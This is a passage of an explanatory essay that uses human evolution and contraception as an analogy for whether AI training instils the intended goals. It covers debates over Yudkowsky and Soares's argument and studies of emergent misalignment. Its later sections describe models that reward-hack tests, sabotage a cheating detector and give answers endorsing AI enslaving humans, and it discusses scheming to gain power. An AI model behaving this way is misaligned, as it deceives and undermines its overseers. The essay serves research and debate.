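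This is also a problem for genetic forecasts, and it means that a stable link between inherited differences and family size is the hardest of the three requirements to meet. Song and Zhang found that variants associated with more children in one British generation were associated with fewer in the next. Among Swedish women, the relationship between income and family size changed within about 30 years. Darwin's argument requires the same motives to lead to larger families for thousands of years, and only two or three generations have passed since the pill went on sale. Collins and Page may be right that birth rates will rise if inherited differences keep their present effects, but recent history gives little reason to expect those effects to last.

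Cultural differences in fertility can also lead to genetic selection. In *Religion, fertility and genes* (2011), the economist Robert Rowthorn imagined a gene variant that affects fertility only by making people more likely to join or stay in a religion whose members have large families. Some members leave in each generation and carry the variant into the rest of the population, which slows its spread. But if the religion's advantage in births continues and members mostly marry one another, Rowthorn's model predicts that the variant will eventually become common even with a high rate of departure. Selection would then have favoured an inclination towards religion, even though the custom of having large families was not itself genetically inherited.

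## What the human case shows about other processes without foresight

Natural selection has no foresight, and neither does the usual method of training AI systems. A language model, an AI system that produces text, contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program measures how far the model's output is from what the developers want. Gradient descent then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, without anyone choosing the resulting dispositions one by one.

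Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treat the human case as a warning about this procedure. In the fourth chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), "You Don't Get What You Train For", they make an argument that we can set out in three steps:

1. Selection optimised humans for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive fitness.
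3. So training an AI system on a goal need not produce a system that pursues that goal.

Humans are a better example than beetles because people can understand what fitness is. A beetle could not pursue fitness however it evolved, but people who understand natural selection still use contraception. So a system can understand what the process that built it was selecting for and not care about it.

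The conclusion is only a "need not" claim, and a single relevant example is enough to support it. Yudkowsky and Soares also believe a much stronger claim, that advanced AI built with present methods would have alien preferences and kill everyone. The human case is much weaker evidence for that.

### Did selection optimise humans for fitness?

Kaj Sotala disputes the first premise. In his view, selection favours particular traits, which change as conditions change, and fitness only measures how strongly selection favours them. In nineteenth-century England, soot darkened the trees near factories, and dark peppered moths became common there because birds had trouble seeing them. When the air became cleaner, light moths became common again. If a breeder who likes light moths lets only the lightest ones reproduce, the gene variants for lightness will have high fitness. But it would be odd to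 say she is breeding for fitness, and Sotala thinks it is just as odd to say that the birds were selecting for it.

Sotala argues that our ancestors were selected for enjoying sex, caring for children, feeling jealous and much else, and that people still do all of these things. He also points out that people limited their families long before modern contraception. He therefore draws nearly the opposite lesson about AI, that because developers can train a system on the same criterion throughout, it should acquire the disposition they want even more reliably than humans acquired theirs.

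The comparison with the breeder is incomplete because she could prefer either colour for no reason, and her choice would determine which moths succeeded. In the wild, the colour that spread was whichever one helped moths survive and reproduce. A moth that could match its colour to the local bark would have had an advantage throughout. So we can describe selection as favouring fitness, or as favouring a long list of traits that were each useful in particular conditions. As with reaction norms, the two descriptions cover the same facts.

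The argument about AI works with either description. Selection favoured whatever dispositions coincided with reproductive success in past conditions, and training favours whatever dispositions coincide with a good score on past examples. If two dispositions lead to the same behaviour in all of those cases, they receive the same score. Sotala agrees that a disposition may stop serving its original purpose when conditions change. He objects only to the claim that humans have abandoned what selection favoured in them.

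His optimism about AI depends on comparing "trained to care about human values" with "selected to care about offspring". But developers cannot reward caring directly, so they reward answers that people or other programs rate highly. A system that cares about a user's health may receive the same ratings as one that has only learned to sound caring, much as a desire for sex and a desire for sex that leads to conception once produced the same number of children. Keeping the criterion constant prevents reversals like the moths', but it does not help developers tell these two systems apart.

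### Have humans failed by selection's standard?

Yudkowsky and Soares support the second premise partly with the sperm bank example and partly by asking how much parents care about genes. In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book, they imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules. It protects the child from every disease and leaves her personality unchanged. They expect most parents would eventually accept it, which would mean that parents love their children and do not care much about the genes. Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* has a harsher version, in which you are killed and replaced by something that spreads your genes as efficiently as possible, an outcome that would delight someone who cared only about fitness.

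These are guesses about offers nobody has received, but they seem right. Jacob Cannell doesn't really dispute them. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he argues that they are beside the point because we should judge an optimisation process by its results rather than by what its products think about. By his measure, humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. The title refers to Soares's idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system suddenly becomes much more capable and the methods that had kept it aligned stop working. Cannell says that if human intelligence was such a turn, it was a great success for selection.

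Cannell also asks why we have not found the ruins of other intelligent species that became too clever to reproduce. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence. As far as we know, only one species has ever developed advanced technology, so there may be no ruins only because no other species got that far.

A more serious difficulty is that selection makes variants more common relative to their alternatives, and this can shrink a population. In a textbook example that Sotala uses, some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. Suppose that each bush leaves an average of 1 surviving offspring. A tree among bushes spends energy on its trunk but takes enough light from them to leave 1.2, so trees spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they shade one another and each leaves only 0.9. The population then falls, even though selection favoured trunks throughout. The size of the human population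 therefore does not measure how well people do what selection favoured.

Even so, Cannell's point matters for AI because developers do care about overall results. For a very long time, people had enough children without thinking about fitness, because several imperfect motives together were good enough. He adds that if these motives failed, people who deliberately sought descendants would become more common, which is close to Darwin's prediction. But that correction takes many generations and needs a varied population. Cannell accepts that his comparison fails if a single AI system suddenly takes over the world, since there would be no others to make up for its faults.

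### Genes build brains that learn

Selection changes genomes rather than writing values into brains, and the brain that a genome builds learns most of what it knows after birth. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), argues that this makes evolution a poor guide to AI. He estimates that a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection makes one. Nearly everything a person has learned is lost when she dies, except what she has passed on through culture.

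Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the trained system itself. No sensible developer would reproduce the human case, which Pope says would require building a learner whose internal rewards made no reference to human values, giving it about a billion times as much optimisation as was used to design it, and then leaving it alone.

Pope also denies that people moved from a training environment to a new one. A child born in 1990 learned in modern surroundings from the start. In AI terms, ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs, so the differences between them are weak evidence of how a trained system will behave in a new situation.

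This is a good objection to treating a whole species as one trained system, but it is less convincing for contraception. Many of the first women to take the pill had grown up before it existed, so they had formed their desires in one environment and acted on them in another. They probably knew about condoms and withdrawal, so the new environment was not entirely new, but they did not have to grow up with the pill to want sex without pregnancy. Children everywhere also inherit some of the same responses, such as a liking for sweetness, and these affect what they learn to want.

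Pope's objection also depends on how developers build AI systems. *A lens on the sharp left turn* describes a thought experiment by Steven Byrnes, in which a designer called Ev sets up humanity's starting conditions and then goes away for 100,000 years. A company that gave an AI system a few built-in rewards and let it learn for years without supervision would be in much the same position. The human case would be more relevant to that system than it is to a model that developers train, test and release with fixed parameters.

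### From "may diverge" to "will diverge disastrously"

Soares regards it as uncontroversial that people trade fitness off against other things. He finds it less obvious, but still clear, that the future would be terrible if an AI system valued goodness only as much as people value fitness.

His main reason for the stronger claim is that a small mismatch can grow as a system becomes more powerful. In ordinary life, loving your children and spreading your genes lead to much the same behaviour. The two lead to different behaviour only when someone can offer children without DNA. Yudkowsky and Soares think people have accepted nearly every such bargain that technology has made possible, such as sex without pregnancy. They expect a powerful AI system with a slight concern for friendliness to invent something that satisfies this concern but is worthless to us.

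Some human dispositions, however, evidently stay attached to a person or thing in the world even when an easier substitute is available. Dolls and pets provide some of the pleasures of looking after a child and take far less work, yet most parents would not exchange a child for either, because they care about the child and not only about the feelings a child produces. We cannot tell from the human case whether an AI system's dispositions would be like this.

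Yudkowsky and Soares write that it would have been very hard to foresee that humans would like ice cream, the sweetener sucralose or sex with contraception. Falk Lieder disagrees in a January 2026 comment on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. In each case, he says, a mechanism evolved to detect that someone had achieved an important subgoal, and something else can now trigger it. If so, developers could look for such mechanisms in advance. But Lieder's explanation is easy to give after the fact. Someone who knew that humans could taste sweetness could have guessed that they would like something sweet without calories. That person could not necessarily have guessed which of humans' many motives technology would separate from reproduction first.

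The human case also cannot be used to estimate how much harm a divergence would do, because selection has no interests and its unmet "goal" harms nobody. A disaster requires that an AI system pursue something incompatible with human survival and have enough power to succeed, and each condition needs its own evidence. The human case does support the claim that success under past conditions does not guarantee the same result under new ones.

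### Shared parameters and shared genes

The same conclusion follows from the mathematics of training. Suppose that *f(x)* is a network's output, a single number, for an input *x*. Developers train it on another input, *x′*, where the output is too low by an amount *e*. One small step of gradient descent for squared error then changes the output on *x* as well:

*change in f(x) ≈ η × e × K(x, x′)*

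*K(x, x′) = Σ_k [∂f(x)/∂θ_k × ∂f(x′)/∂θ_k]*

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and *θ_k* is one of the parameters. *∂f(x)/∂θ_k* is how fast the output on *x* rises as that parameter rises. To find *K*, we multiply this rate by the corresponding rate for *x′* and sum the products over all parameters. *K* is called the neural tangent kernel, and it measures how far the outputs on the two inputs depend on the same parameters in the same way.

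Suppose a network has only two parameters. On the training input, its output rises by 1 per unit of the first parameter and by 2 per unit of the second. On an input that never occurs in training, these rates are 0 and 1.5. The kernel for the two inputs is (1 × 0) + (2 × 1.5) = 3. If the error is 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, one training step raises the output by about 0.05 on the training input and by 0.03 on the unseen input, without any check on whether the second change is correct. If the rates for the unseen input were 2 and −1, the kernel would be zero and the output on that input would not change.

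Correlated responses in Lande's equation work in much the same way. If the effects of gene variants add up and the variants occur independently of one another, the genetic covariance between two traits is

*C = Σ_k (a_1k × a_2k × V_k)*

where *a_1k* and *a_2k* are the effects of variant *k* on the two traits and *V_k* measures how much people differ in whether they carry it. In both formulas, we multiply two effects of a shared cause and add up the results. An input that never occurs in training is like the contraceptive pill in 1800. It produces no error, so no step of training is ever a response to it, but training on other inputs can still change what the network will do when it finally occurs.

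If everyone carries the same variant, *V_k* is zero and selection has no effect. Gradient descent needs no such variation, because it calculates how the output would change if each parameter were slightly different. Each formula describes only one small step. The kernel can change during training and *G* can change between generations, so neither formula alone predicts the result of a long process.

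Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, takes the parallel further in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law* (2025). He uses the Price equation to write the change in a learning system, or in a population, as

*change = metric × force + bias + noise*

The force is the direction that improves performance. The metric determines how readily the system moves in each direction, and the bias covers changes from other sources, such as momentum from earlier steps. In Lande's equation, the force is *β* and the metric is *G*. In plain gradient descent, the metric is the learning rate. Frank shows that many other methods fit the same formula. Because the formula describes nearly every method of learning, it cannot be used to predict how a particular system will behave in a new situation.

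A process without foresight can sometimes prepare a system well for new conditions. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, simulated populations whose genes regulated one another during development. Selection favoured different target forms as the environment changed. Some populations evolved a developmental system that could readily produce forms that selection had never favoured but that shared the underlying structure of past targets. Others fitted the past targets and were poor at producing anything else.

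Engineers see the same difference in machine learning, where a network that memorises its training examples does badly on new ones. Kouvaris and colleagues found that some of the engineers' remedies, such as adding noise and penalising unnecessary connections, also worked in the simulated populations. The results come from a simplified model, but they explain why mismatch is not inevitable. If a new environment has the same underlying structure as the old ones, behaviour that worked before may work again. Contraception, by contrast, changed the relationship between having sex and having children, which had held throughout our ancestry.

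### What developers can do and selection cannot

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, compares training to dog breeding. Breeders chose which animals reproduced and what conditions they lived in, and developers likewise choose a model's data and rewards. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Developers can also prepare a model for an unusual situation by including examples of it in training, whereas natural selection could not prepare humans for the contraceptive pill.

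But choosing the reward does not guarantee the intended result. The reply itself gives the example of a model encouraging a user's delusions because its developers also trained it to be enjoyable to talk to.

Developers can also test a model in thousands of invented situations before its release and retrain it each time they find a fault, whereas natural selection has had little time to respond to the contraceptive pill. Retraining depends on noticing the fault, and developers could miss one if a model behaved well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines this possibility. His personal estimate of its probability was roughly 25 per cent for models trained with standard methods and sophisticated enough to do it.

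The third advantage is that gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, whereas selection depends on useful mutations in a genome that affects the brain only through development. In a passage on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagined an "Evolution Fairy" who could have made creatures that cared only about inclusive fitness. Selection could not easily do this because nobody's brain contained the concept. Language models already contain concepts such as human welfare, so training may be able to attach a motive to those concepts. But a model could understand human welfare without caring about it, just as people can understand inclusive fitness without caring about it.

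Yudkowsky and Soares agree that these differences exist, but think some of them make matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, so selection could not fit a complete guide to lying into it. They suggest that making people friendly was a simpler way to make them seem friendly. Gradient descent can store far more patterns, so it relies less on such shortcuts, and a model could learn to sound friendly without being friendly.

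This is speculative. It implies that a trained model's behaviour might consist largely of separate patterns, in which case training it on one narrow task should change little else. Researchers have tested whether narrow training changes other behaviour.

### Narrow training and broad dispositions

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and received code with a security flaw and no warning about it. The researchers then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers. About 20 per cent were what the researchers called misaligned. Some, for example, endorsed AI enslaving humans or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

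The most informative comparison used the same kind of insecure code, but the user said it was for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers. So writing insecure code was not enough to cause the broader change, and the context also mattered. We could describe the first model's training as favouring "writes insecure code" or "harms the user without telling him", the same problem of grain as with sex drive. The comparison suggests that the broader description is closer to what the model learned.

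The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that the researchers had picked. On a larger set that they fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, the rate reached 50 per cent for some models. The trained models did not behave badly all the time, so "broad disposition" here means a higher chance of misaligned answers in many kinds of conversation, not a single hidden goal.

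Later research found that the effect was not limited to code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of answers were misaligned, and even a model with half a billion parameters showed the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced much of it to patterns of activity inside the model that also occur when it processes speech by morally dubious characters. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to reverse the change, which is much faster than any correction selection can make.

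In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately trained models on harmful examples. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) came closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then rewarded it for passing real tests on which cheating was possible. One trick was to make a program stop early in a way that the test counted as success. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time began to misbehave in situations where it had not been rewarded for doing so. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the program in 12 per cent of cases.

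The researchers then changed the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in these tests. It still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. As with the computer security class, nearly the same behaviour led to a very different disposition when the context changed. Developers can use this to influence how a model generalises if they know which behaviour to expect.

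Anthropic's experiment is still somewhat artificial, because the researchers supplied the documents about cheating and chose tests on which cheating would work. But their attempt to repair the model was realistic. They gave it standard safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it had to act on its own.
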